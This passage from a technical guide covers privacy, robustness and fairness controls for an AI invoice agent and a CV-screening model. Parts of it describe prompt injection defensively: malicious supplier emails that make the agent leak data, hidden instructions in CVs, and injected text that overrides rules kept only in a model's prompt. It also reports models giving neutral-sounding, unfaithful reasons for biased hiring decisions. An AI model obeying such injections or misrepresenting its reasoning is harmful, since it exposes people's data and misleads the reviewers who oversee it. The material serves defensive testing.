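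3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, so it is large enough to obscure any single example.
4. It divides by the batch size and updates the weights.
5. It adds the privacy loss from this update to a running total and stops before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

Clipping without noise is unreliable. In tests by Noor and colleagues, it cut Llama's leakage of details that appeared ten times from 64.4% to almost nothing, but the model revealed every detail that appeared 50 times. For Gemma 3, clipping increased leakage at 50 appearances from 61.7% to 83.3%. When the researchers added noise to reach ε = 5, none of their 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded. The formula doesn't fully explain this result, because its limit for a detail with 50 separate copies is far too loose to be informative.

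The running total in step 5 also depends on how the program selects batches in step 1. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) report in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that most implementations shuffle the data and divide it into batches, but calculate ε as if they had drawn each example independently, so the real guarantee can be weaker than the reported one. A requirement for private training should therefore specify ε, δ, what counts as one record, and the sampling method.

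Ertan and van Dijk also prove that strong worst-case privacy needs substantial noise. For one pass through the data in M updates, the noise level σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M), or an attacker who sees every update gains a large advantage over guessing. Increasing M from a thousand to a million only lowers this minimum from about 0.27 to 0.19. An attacker who sees only the finished model has much less information, so the result is more a limit on what a team can guarantee than a prediction of actual leaks.

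### VaultGemma and the cost in accuracy

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, has one billion weights and used private training from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They gave the model the beginnings of about a million training passages and found no case where it reproduced the continuation. Every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with had memorized some text.

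VaultGemma answered 11.24% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 39.75% for Gemma 3 1B. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 39.09% against 61.04%. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design. Google considers VaultGemma about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

The guarantee applies to each sequence rather than to each person or fact. In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model can still learn a fact that occurs in many sequences. They recommend protecting all of a user's data as a unit where records clearly belong to particular people, as they do in some applications.

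Training a base model privately doesn't protect data that someone adds later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma in the ordinary way, it revealed 45.8% of the details that appeared 50 times. Likewise, private fine-tuning doesn't protect the original training data, so a supplier that calls its model private needs to specify which data is protected.

Private fine-tuning reduced accuracy for all four models that Noor and colleagues tested. The table compares ordinary training with private training at ε = 5 on two tasks: sorting news articles into four topics, and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

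| Model | News topics, ordinary | News topics, private | Sentence pairs, ordinary | Sentence pairs, private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

VaultGemma's last score is about what guessing among three answers would achieve. But these figures may overstate how much private training lowers scores, because the researchers used batches of only 64 examples. Private training works better with large batches, which spread the noise over more examples. VaultGemma's original training used about 518,000 sequences per batch.

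Private training also makes models state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. They also fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on articles about recent AI products. Its share of correct claims was 37.7% with ordinary training, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. It had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it seems to have learned little or nothing about these products.

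Private training could make the screening model learn less from unusual careers, since few other CVs contain the same information. The team should compare versions trained with and without privacy protection on applicants with such careers, as well as on the average applicant.

### Checking permissions before retrieval

The invoice agent's main privacy risk comes from the documents it can search. Retrieval software usually converts each document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the vectors closest to the user's question. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a search that doesn't take into account who is asking. If a clerk asks about a supplier called Meyer, the closest match might be the personnel file of an employee called Meyer.

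The software should therefore check permissions before any text reaches the model, and it should use the permissions of the person asking. If the agent searches with an account that can open every folder, every clerk can in effect read every folder. The safe set is:

documents for this request = documents the agent may read ∩ documents the user may read

An instruction such as "Do not show salaries to clerks" does not reliably restrict access, because the model has already received the salaries and a prompt injection could get it to reveal them. Asking another model to judge access is also unreliable. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a filter of this kind that reached 85% accuracy on a synthetic test. The team should instead use a fixed rule that compares the user's groups with the document's access list.

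When other people will receive the answer, the system needs to check their permissions as well as the user's. A supplier's malicious email could get the agent to reply with information that the clerk may read but the supplier may not. Bhatt and colleagues showed that such attacks can succeed even when a person reviews the messages. They propose that the agent use only content that everyone in the exchange may read. This strict rule would prevent the agent from consulting an internal note about the supplier's late deliveries, but it doesn't depend on anyone spotting the leak.

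Under one rule for fine-tuned models, a user may use a model only if they may read every document it was trained on. Microsoft uses a version of this rule in Copilot Tuning. Adding training documents can make a model more useful but reduce the number of people who may use it. Taken literally, the rule would bar a recruiter who can see only their own vacancies from using a candidate-screening model trained on records from other vacancies. The company might reasonably make an exception for a model that returns only a score, but someone should approve the exception and record the reason.

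The vector store needs the same protection as the documents it indexes, because an attacker can recover most of the original text from a vector. Deleting a document must also delete its vectors.

To test retrieval, the team can put a made-up phrase in a file that only the personnel department may open, then search for the phrase from a clerk's account. The control passes if the log shows that the file never reached the model. Checking only the answer would miss a file that the model received but did not mention. The tester should then grant the clerk access, withdraw it and search again, in case the system has kept an old copy of the permissions. *AGL-1* (2026) lists the minimum evidence for each retrieval: the query, the user's or agent's identity, the access decision and its reason, and the identifiers and versions of the sources.

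### Logs, memory and retention

Investigators need detailed logs, but every stored prompt is another copy of someone's information. Minimisation means collecting and keeping only what the task requires. NIST lists SI-12(02), which covers minimising personal data in testing, training and research, as a candidate control for its predictive AI overlay.

*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) concludes that how useful sensitive information is to a model depends heavily on the context. A supplier's account number is essential for checking a payment but useless for summarizing overdue invoices. The team should decide which fields the model needs for each task.

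Redaction replaces a detail with a label such as "PHONE-17" before the system stores the text or sends it to a supplier. Software can find account numbers and email addresses by their format. It is less reliable at finding indirect clues, such as "the only female crane operator in Tromsø", which can identify someone the text doesn't name. If investigators may need the original details, the company can keep the list linking them to their labels in a separate store with tighter access.

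Retention limits determine when the system deletes what remains. The periods below are illustrative, and the law may require others.

| Data | Limit | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CV text on the scoring server | 24 hours | The applicant database already holds the CV |
| Score, model version and reviewer's decision | Six months after the vacancy closes | A rejected applicant may complain |
| Invoice agent's working memory | End of the task | The next invoice doesn't need it |
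| Payment and approval records | The period in accounting law | Auditors may ask for them |

In a test copy of the system, a tester can enter a fictional applicant, move the clock past the deletion date and search every store for the name, including backups and the vector index. For a rented model, the contract should state how long the supplier keeps prompts and answers, because the team can't search the supplier's servers.

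### What deletion leaves in the model

Deleting a person's CV from a database doesn't change a model already trained on it. Training spreads the influence of each record across the weights, so there is no single entry to erase. An output filter can block the person's name, but the information may still be in the weights.

The surest remedy is to leave her record out of the training data for the next update, when the screening team retrains from the base model anyway. The team also has to withdraw any older release trained on her record, because rolling back to one would undo the removal.

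Machine unlearning is meant to remove a record's influence from a model without full retraining. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) presents a statistical test for whether two sets of observations come from different distributions, which can help an auditor check whether unlearning worked. *Machine unlearning* (Nachez) reports that Google has not yet validated the test on large language models. A supplier that offers unlearning instead of retraining should therefore provide its own evidence that unlearning works on the model in question.

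### Testing for leaks

Teams can measure leakage from training by planting made-up records, often called canaries. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, use this procedure:

1. Generate a set of fictional records and divide it randomly in half.
2. Add one half to the training data and keep the other half out as a control.
3. Train the model with the settings planned for release.
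4. Give the model the start of each record and see whether it completes the rest. Subtract the successes on the control half, which are lucky guesses.
5. Run a membership test, which tries to tell from the model's behaviour which records it trained on.

For the membership test, they score each record c by how much fine-tuning raised its probability:

s(c) = log Pr(c | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(c | base model)

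If the planted records score clearly higher than the controls, the model has retained something about them, but that doesn't mean anyone can extract them. In tests by Noor and colleagues, membership scores separated training records from others almost perfectly for several models, but the same kind of score was barely better than chance at predicting which details an attacker could recover. A team therefore needs to test for both membership and extraction.

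Membership tests can also expose a false privacy claim. By the definition of differential privacy, a test that flags a share TPR of planted records and a share FPR of controls implies:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If a test flags 30% of planted records and 3% of controls, ε must be at least about 2.3, before allowing for sampling error. A supplier that advertised ε = 1 would have made a mistake, perhaps in the code that adds the noise. But a low result doesn't confirm the claim, because the formula gives only a minimum, which a better attack might raise.

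The same ε can also allow different amounts of leakage in practice. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran membership tests on models fine-tuned at ε = 8. They measured how often a training record scored higher than an unused one, where guessing would give 50%. With one fine-tuning method, this happened 63% of the time for data unlike the model's original training data and 90% of the time for similar data. The difference was much smaller on average, and it reversed when they trained only the model's last layer, so a team should test its own combination of model, data and method.

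The choice of planted records also matters, because records that are too ordinary or too random could make a leaky model look safe. Mitchell and colleagues found the strongest evidence of leakage with unusual but fairly natural text generated by a language model. Some of these records leaked under private training even when no other kind they tried showed a significant leak.

Suppose the screening team plants 200 phone numbers and recovers none. If the attempts are independent, the team can be 95% confident that this attack would recover fewer than about 1.5% of similar numbers. The result doesn't apply to better attacks or to numbers that appear more often. Mitchell and colleagues call a clean audit "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private, and also recommend formal methods such as DP-SGD.

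They also advise planting the records when training the model that the team will release, so that the test covers the actual product. The screening team would need to do this carefully, because the model also learns whom to favour from a fictional CV marked "hired". The team should plant few CVs, assign their outcomes at random and check that they don't noticeably change real applicants' scores.

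## Controls for accuracy, robustness and fairness

The applicant-screening model can protect people's personal data and still make poor decisions. It might reject suitable applicants, change a score because of a trivial edit to a CV, or favour one group over another. A fixed rule can't prevent these errors the way a gateway blocks payments to unregistered accounts, because nobody knows the correct score in advance. The team can instead send doubtful cases to a recruiter, train the model to make fewer errors, and hold back releases that miss a target.

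### Abstaining when the model is uncertain

A system abstains when it gives no answer and passes the case to a person. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a job applicant is suitable. The team could send every applicant with an estimate between 30% and 70% to a recruiter, but those limits would be arbitrary, and the estimates may be wrong.

Conformal prediction uses past cases to set the limits. Suppose the company knows whether 99 past applicants were suitable and didn't use them for training. The team wants the system to be wrong about at most 10% of applicants. The method has three steps:

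1. For each past applicant, the software computes an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the model gave a suitable applicant an 80% chance of being suitable, the error score is 0.2.
2. The software sorts the 99 error scores and picks a cut-off. For n past cases and an error target α, *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) puts the cut-off at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 0.9 × 100, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
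3. For a new applicant, the software considers the answers "suitable" and "unsuitable" and keeps each one whose error score would be no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.70, the software keeps every answer with a probability of at least 30%. For an applicant with an 85% chance of being suitable, it keeps only "suitable". For an applicant with a 55% chance, it keeps both answers, so the system abstains. With a cut-off of 0.40, it would keep neither answer for the second applicant, which is also a reason to ask a recruiter.

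The method guarantees that:

Pr(the software keeps the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

If the new applicant resembles the 99 past ones, their error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. "Resembles" here means that the cases are exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines cases as exchangeable if shuffling their order doesn't change their joint probability. The guarantee needs no other assumption about the data and works with any model.

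The assumption fails if the company starts recruiting in another country, or if applicants begin writing their CVs with a chatbot. It can also fail from the start, because the company knows outcomes only for people it interviewed. The guarantee then applies only to applicants similar to those people. To cover everyone who applies, the company would have to assess 99 applicants chosen at random, including some it would normally reject.

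*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is also only an average. If the software keeps the correct answer for 92% of 900 applicants with ordinary careers and 72% of 100 with unusual ones, it still reaches 90% overall. The team should therefore check the results for each group and how often the system abstains, since an applicant who has to wait for a recruiter may miss the vacancy.

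A shortlist can be mostly wrong even when the system achieves 90% coverage. If only 30 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, the system can meet its target while being wrong about 100 people, all of whom could be on the shortlist. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows this with a search for drugs against HIV, where only 3% of the candidates were active. At 90% coverage, about 80% of the drugs the method confidently selected were inactive.

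Their own method controls the share of errors in the shortlist instead. It compares each applicant with past cases to measure how strong the evidence of suitability is, then sets the cutoff for the whole shortlist at once. It met its error targets on a dataset of 215 job applicants. A later version, in *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025), handles applicants as they arrive. On a recruitment dataset of 1,500 entries, its share of false selections stayed close to the 20% target. Jin and Candès note that a company can also use the method to limit the share of qualified people among those it rejects. That seems a better use for the screening model, because a recruiter can correct a bad shortlisting at the interview but may never see a wrongly rejected applicant.

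### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Because conformal prediction assumes familiar cases, the team also needs to detect unfamiliar ones. The drift alerts described earlier detect a change across many applicants, whereas an unfamiliar-input detector examines one CV at a time. Most such detectors use the screening model itself. Some check whether the model is uncertain, and others check whether its internal representation of the CV is far from those of the training examples.

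Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither check measures unfamiliarity. A model that has learned to distinguish cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has the features the model uses to tell dogs from cats. The model may also be uncertain about an ordinary picture. In one test, they trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models and extra training on unusual examples didn't remove the underlying problem.

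A screening model trained on accountants' CVs could similarly give a nurse's CV a confident score because it mentions managing a budget, as many accountants' CVs do. The team can catch many such cases with ordinary rules, such as refusing to score a CV if its occupation or language had fewer than 200 examples in the training data. These rules only catch the kinds of unfamiliar CVs that the team thought of, so a detector may still be useful as an additional check.

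### Adversarial training

Robustness means that irrelevant changes to an input don't change the answer. Adversarial training is meant to produce it by adding deliberately difficult examples to the training data. The training program searches for a small change that increases the model's error, such as replacing a word in a CV with a synonym. It then trains the model to give the right answer anyway, and repeats the search because the updated model may have new weaknesses.

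Most published results concern images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the most robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 75.28% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The best ordinary model reached 99.5% on unaltered images. On average, robust models were 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the test.

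The screening team should measure accuracy on unaltered CVs before and after adversarial training, because a five-point drop in accuracy could harm more honest applicants than the training protects from manipulated CVs.

### Randomised smoothing and certified radii

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee against every change up to a certain size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a version for images. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and returns the model's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer stays the same for any change smaller than the certified radius:

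R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p₂ is the probability of the second most common. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. More noise increases the radius if the probabilities stay the same, but it also makes the image harder to recognise. The software can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

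On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixels by about 8 levels each. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and almost ten times faster certification.

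Another approach builds a limit on sensitivity into the model. If the output can change at most K times as fast as the input, a two-way classifier with output f(x) gives the same answer for all inputs within a radius of |f(x)| / K around x. This guarantee is certain and needs no sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used it to certify 41.2% of ImageNet images at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. A separate model certified 22.4% at a radius of 1, less than smoothing achieved in 2019. Even the best of these models would be too inaccurate for most practical uses, since the first classified only 57.0% of unaltered images correctly and the second only 41.0%.

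These guarantees are narrower than the word "certified" may suggest. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the answer can't change within the certified radius but may already be wrong. A model that called every applicant unsuitable would have an unlimited radius. An input altered by an attacker can also have a certificate, so a certificate doesn't rule out tampering.

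The radius also covers only small changes. Cullen and colleagues mention rotated images, backdoors and stolen models as threats outside it. A CV with a hidden instruction to the model falls outside it too, because the instruction adds whole sentences. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a study that found hidden prompt injections in around 1% of about 200,000 real CVs.

Small changes to a CV can matter, unlike small changes to a photograph. Changing "2 years" to "12 years" adds only one character but should change the score. The team should therefore list the edits that must not affect the score, such as a new font, a different order of sections or a synonym, and test those.

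### Measuring fairness with selection rates

Suppose the screening model selects 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, and their ratio is:

20% / 30% ≈ 0.67

US guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, so this result would call for an investigation. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against job discrimination, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently these ones. If they are withdrawn, a company could still use four-fifths as its own threshold.

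A ratio of 0.67 doesn't prove discrimination. If the model had selected six of 20 men and four of 20 women, the ratio would be the same, but chance alone would produce a gap that large more than half the time. Passing doesn't prove fairness either, because a model that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1. The ratio also doesn't show whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that this is the key question in US civil rights law.

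### Why fairness measures conflict

Another definition of fairness requires equal error rates, so that suitable applicants have the same chance of selection in every group, and so do unsuitable ones. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 men and 200 of the 1,000 women are suitable, and the model selects 60% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones in both groups.

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
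| Suitable applicants selected | 240 of 400 | 120 of 200 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 60 of 600 | 80 of 800 |
| Total selected | 300 (30%) | 200 (20%) |

The error rates are equal, but the selection rates fail the four-fifths threshold. To equalise the selection rates, the company could lower the bar for women and select 100 more. If 30 of them were suitable and 70 weren't, it would select 75% of suitable women but still 60% of suitable men.

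The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let s be the share of a group that is suitable, t the share of suitable applicants that the model selects, and f the share of unsuitable ones. Then:

selection rate = s × t + (1 − s) × f

If t and f are the same in both groups, the difference between their selection rates is:

(s₁ − s₂) × (t − f)

A model can give two groups equal selection rates as well as equal false positive and false negative rates only if both groups have the same share of suitable people, or if the model selects suitable and unsuitable people equally often.

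The calculation assumes that the numbers of suitable men and women are known. In practice, the company would estimate them from past hiring decisions. If recruiters had rejected suitable women, the records would understate how many were suitable, and a system with equal error rates on those records would reproduce the bias. The team therefore has to investigate why the groups differ before it chooses between the measures.

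### Tests with matched CVs

A more direct test changes only the signs of an applicant's identity and checks whether the output changes. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Five language models, including the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version. On average, the male versions received estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher, depending on the model and the role it played.

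The wording also differed between versions, with men more often described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". Where Keita and colleagues could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns alone, that effect explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. When the same models recommended jobs, they suggested only slightly more managerial ones for the male versions. A test of job recommendations alone could therefore have missed most of the problem.

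Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found gaps in the opposite direction when models decided whom to interview. The models favoured women over men and Black over White applicants by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps appeared only after the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. The screening team can't assume its model has either bias, so it should test the model's scores with the prompts and job descriptions the team actually uses.

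### Fairness controls before, during and after training

One way to correct the data before training is to weight each example so that sex and hiring outcome are no longer related. Suppose the records cover 600 men, of whom the company hired 180, and 400 women, of whom it hired 80. At the overall hiring rate of 26%, it would have hired 156 men and 104 women. Each hired man therefore gets a weight of 156/180 ≈ 0.87 and each hired woman 104/80 = 1.3. The same calculation gives the weights for rejected applicants. The method helps if the old decisions were biased, but if they were accurate, it teaches the model something false.

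Removing names and pronouns is simpler but incomplete. Karvonen and Marks found that models also responded to colleges that suggested an applicant's race.

During training, the team can add a penalty for unequal treatment:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (difference in average scores)²

A larger λ allows more prediction error to make the difference smaller. The penalty could instead use the difference in error rates, so the team has to choose a fairness measure first.

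After training, the company could use a different score threshold for each group. This is easy to test, but US law prohibits employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests, and CV scores probably count as such tests. The team could instead tell the model to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, but the gaps of up to 12 points still appeared.

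They got better results by changing the model's internal activity while it ran. They compared average activity on text about different groups to find the directions associated with race and sex, then moved the activity for each new input to the midpoint along those directions. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for some models and by 1% to 3.7% for others. The method requires access to the model's internals. The company has that access for its screening model, but a customer of a hosted model usually doesn't.

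### Explanations for reviewers

The ranking screen could show recruiters a reason for each score, such as "five years of payroll experience". This explanation is meant to keep recruiters from accepting scores based on mistakes and to let rejected applicants find out what to challenge. It can do this only if it reflects what affected the score.

Written explanations from language models often fail this test. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions, even when they wrote out their reasoning first. A recruiter who read only these reasons could not have noticed the bias. Explanations can also introduce stereotypes. In tests by Keita and colleagues, models described the female versions of the CVs with more words about warmth and fewer about ability and drive, largely because they repeated the CVs' wording.

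Neither study included human recruiters, so we don't know whether explanations improve people's decisions. The company could test this by giving recruiters 200 old CVs, 40 of them with deliberately wrong scores, and showing explanations to a random half of the recruiters. If that half caught no more of the wrong scores than the other half, the explanations wouldn't be working as a control. They might even do harm by making wrong scores more convincing.

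In the meantime, the team can make explanations easier to check. Each explanation could link to the line of the CV it refers to, and ordinary software could reject any that mention a qualification the CV doesn't contain. This would stop invented qualifications, but wouldn't show that the linked line affected the score.

### Are these really controls?

Some people object that accuracy and fairness aren't controls, because they depend on values and context. A permission rule either blocks a payment or doesn't, but reasonable people disagree about whether equal selection rates are fair. The conflict between fairness measures supports this objection, since no calculation can settle which measure a company should use.

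But the payment rules also depend on values. The €10,000 limit for a second approval reflects how much risk the directors will accept, and other directors might choose €5,000. In either case, once someone with the authority to set a threshold has chosen one, a team can write it down and test it. NIST takes this approach in its draft overlay, letting each organisation define its own quality metrics. NIST also warns that a minor configuration change could introduce bias, so retests after a change should cover fairness too.

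For the screening model, the requirements might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Property | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Abstention | If the software keeps both answers or neither, it shows no score, and a recruiter reads the CV within two working days |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The system gives no score for an occupation with fewer than 200 training examples |
| Robustness | A new layout or a synonym moves the score by at most 3 points out of 100 in at least 95% of 1,000 tests |
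| Selection rates | Over the last 1,000 applicants, the lowest group's rate is at least 0.8 times the highest; otherwise the company pauses automatic rejections and investigates |
| Matched CVs | Changing only the name and pronouns moves the average score by less than 1 point |
| Explanations | Every qualification in an explanation appears in the CV |

A model could meet all six requirements and still assess applicants poorly, for instance if the company's past hires weren't its best candidates. It could also meet the selection-rate requirement while rejecting suitable women more often than suitable men. A company that considers this unfair needs a separate limit on the difference in error rates between women and men, and has to decide which requirement takes priority when the model can't meet both.

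## Testing whether the controls work

Most of the requirements so far come with a test, such as changing the name on a CV and comparing the scores, but tests are only one kind of evidence. NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022), the companion to its catalogue of controls, gives assessors three methods, called examine, interview and test. An assessor examines a control by reading its documents, settings and logs, or by watching it in use. The assessor can also interview the people who run the control or rely on it. NIST defines testing as running the control "under specified conditions to compare actual with expected behavior".

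### Three ways to check one control

Each method could reveal a different fault in the invoice agent's rule that a new or changed supplier account must be held for three working days and confirmed by phone.

| Method | What the assessor does | A fault it could find | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examine | Reads the procedure, the software's settings and the register's change history | Four accounts changed last month with no record of a call | The running software may not match the settings on file |
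| Interview | Asks clerks how they confirm a changed account | They call the phone number printed on the invoice | Clerks may describe the procedure instead of what they do |
| Test | Changes an account on Friday and requests a payment on Monday | The payment goes out, because the software counts calendar days | The test can't show whether clerks make the calls properly |

The interview reveals the most serious of these faults. Even if the software counted the days correctly, it would release the money after a clerk "confirmed" the account with the fraudster.

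Ross and Pillitteri's *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024) applies the same methods to contractors that hold sensitive government data. It splits each requirement into statements that an assessor can judge separately. If the requirement leaves a value open, the first statement is that the organisation has chosen one. For the account check, the assessor would first confirm that the company has set a waiting period, then check that the software enforces it. The assessor records each statement as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and may choose the second if there isn't enough information to decide. Missing call records could therefore count against the company, even if nobody could show that a clerk had skipped a call.

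NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* describes basic, focused and comprehensive levels of depth and coverage for assessments. A basic check of the register might sample ten account changes and look for obvious gaps, while a comprehensive one might trace every change that year. NIST also recommends considering the order of assessments. Here the assessor should first find out who can edit the register, because the account check is worth little if everyone can.

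### Testing a fixed rule

A permission rule is deterministic, so a tester usually needs to run each case only once. Finding all the cases is harder. The company's approval rule depends on whether a payment exceeds €10,000 and whether it has no approvals, one approval, two from the same person or two from different people. That makes eight combinations. The system should pay in four and hold the payment in the other four, and a tester can run all eight in a few minutes.

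Timing can add more cases to test. Suppose two clerks each approve a €6,000 payment to the same supplier in the same second. If the software checks the supplier's weekly total for both payments before it records either, both could go out with one approval each. The rule is deterministic, but the result depends on which operation finishes first, so the tester should repeat the test many times.

Large sets of rules have too many combinations to test by hand. A program called a model checker can search every state the rules allow and look for one that breaks a stated property, such as "nobody approves their own payment". NIST has developed another method, in which a policy's author checks each new rule against the earlier correct ones instead of tracing all the interactions at the end. Neither method can show whether the company's aims were right. NIST's *Special Publication 800-192* points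 out that correct enforcement depends on a correct policy.

The tester also has to show that no path bypasses the rule. OWASP's *AI security testing* advises sending specially written requests directly to the gateway, without going through the model. This reveals rules that exist only in the model's instructions, which an injected instruction could override. For the invoice agent, the tester can also export a list of every credential that can release money from the accounting system. If there are seven and the gateway uses one, someone has to explain what the other six are for. They might belong to a bulk-upload tool, an old test account or a second agent the tester wasn't told about.

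OWASP recommends confirming that the control works under normal conditions before attacking it. Otherwise the team can't distinguish a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. The tester should also check the test by switching off the account rule in a test copy and making sure the test then fails, because a test that still passes isn't measuring that rule.

### How many trials are enough

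Models and detectors need repeated trials because one result is weak evidence of how often they fail. OWASP recommends reporting a rate instead of a single pass or fail.

Suppose the team sends the invoice agent 300 hostile invoices and none of the attacks succeeds. The observed attack success rate is zero, but the true rate, p, may not be. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

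(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

The team can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. For any test of n trials with no failures, this upper limit is about 3/n.

A rate of 1% may still be too high, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows how the number of clean trials affects this worst case.

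| Trials with no success | Upper 95% limit per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at that limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To show that attacks succeed less than once in a million attempts, the team would need about three million trials without a successful attack. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. A team that can't tolerate one false payment of a million euros should rely on a hard limit, which it can check case by case.

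The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are ten hostile invoices sent 30 times each, the team has learned much more about those ten than about other invoices. The upper limit is about 26% if each invoice counts as one trial.

When some attacks succeed, the team can use a Wilson interval. It contains every true rate that a standard statistical test wouldn't reject, given the result. For an observed rate p̂ in n trials, its limits are:

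(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If two of 100 attacks succeed, the Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. The formula in most textbooks, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives −0.7% to 4.7%, but a success rate can't be negative. If no attack succeeds, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the test proved no attack can succeed.

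Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the textbook interval is unreliable even in many cases where textbooks call it safe. For small samples, they recommend Wilson's interval or one alternative. NIST's *Confidence intervals* adds an exact method for cases with very few failures, and the 1% limit above is exact in this sense. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* uses Wilson intervals to compare layers.

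These intervals measure how much chance could have affected the result. They don't account for a poor choice of attacks, which matters because a real attacker doesn't pick at random from the team's list.

### Attackers who adapt

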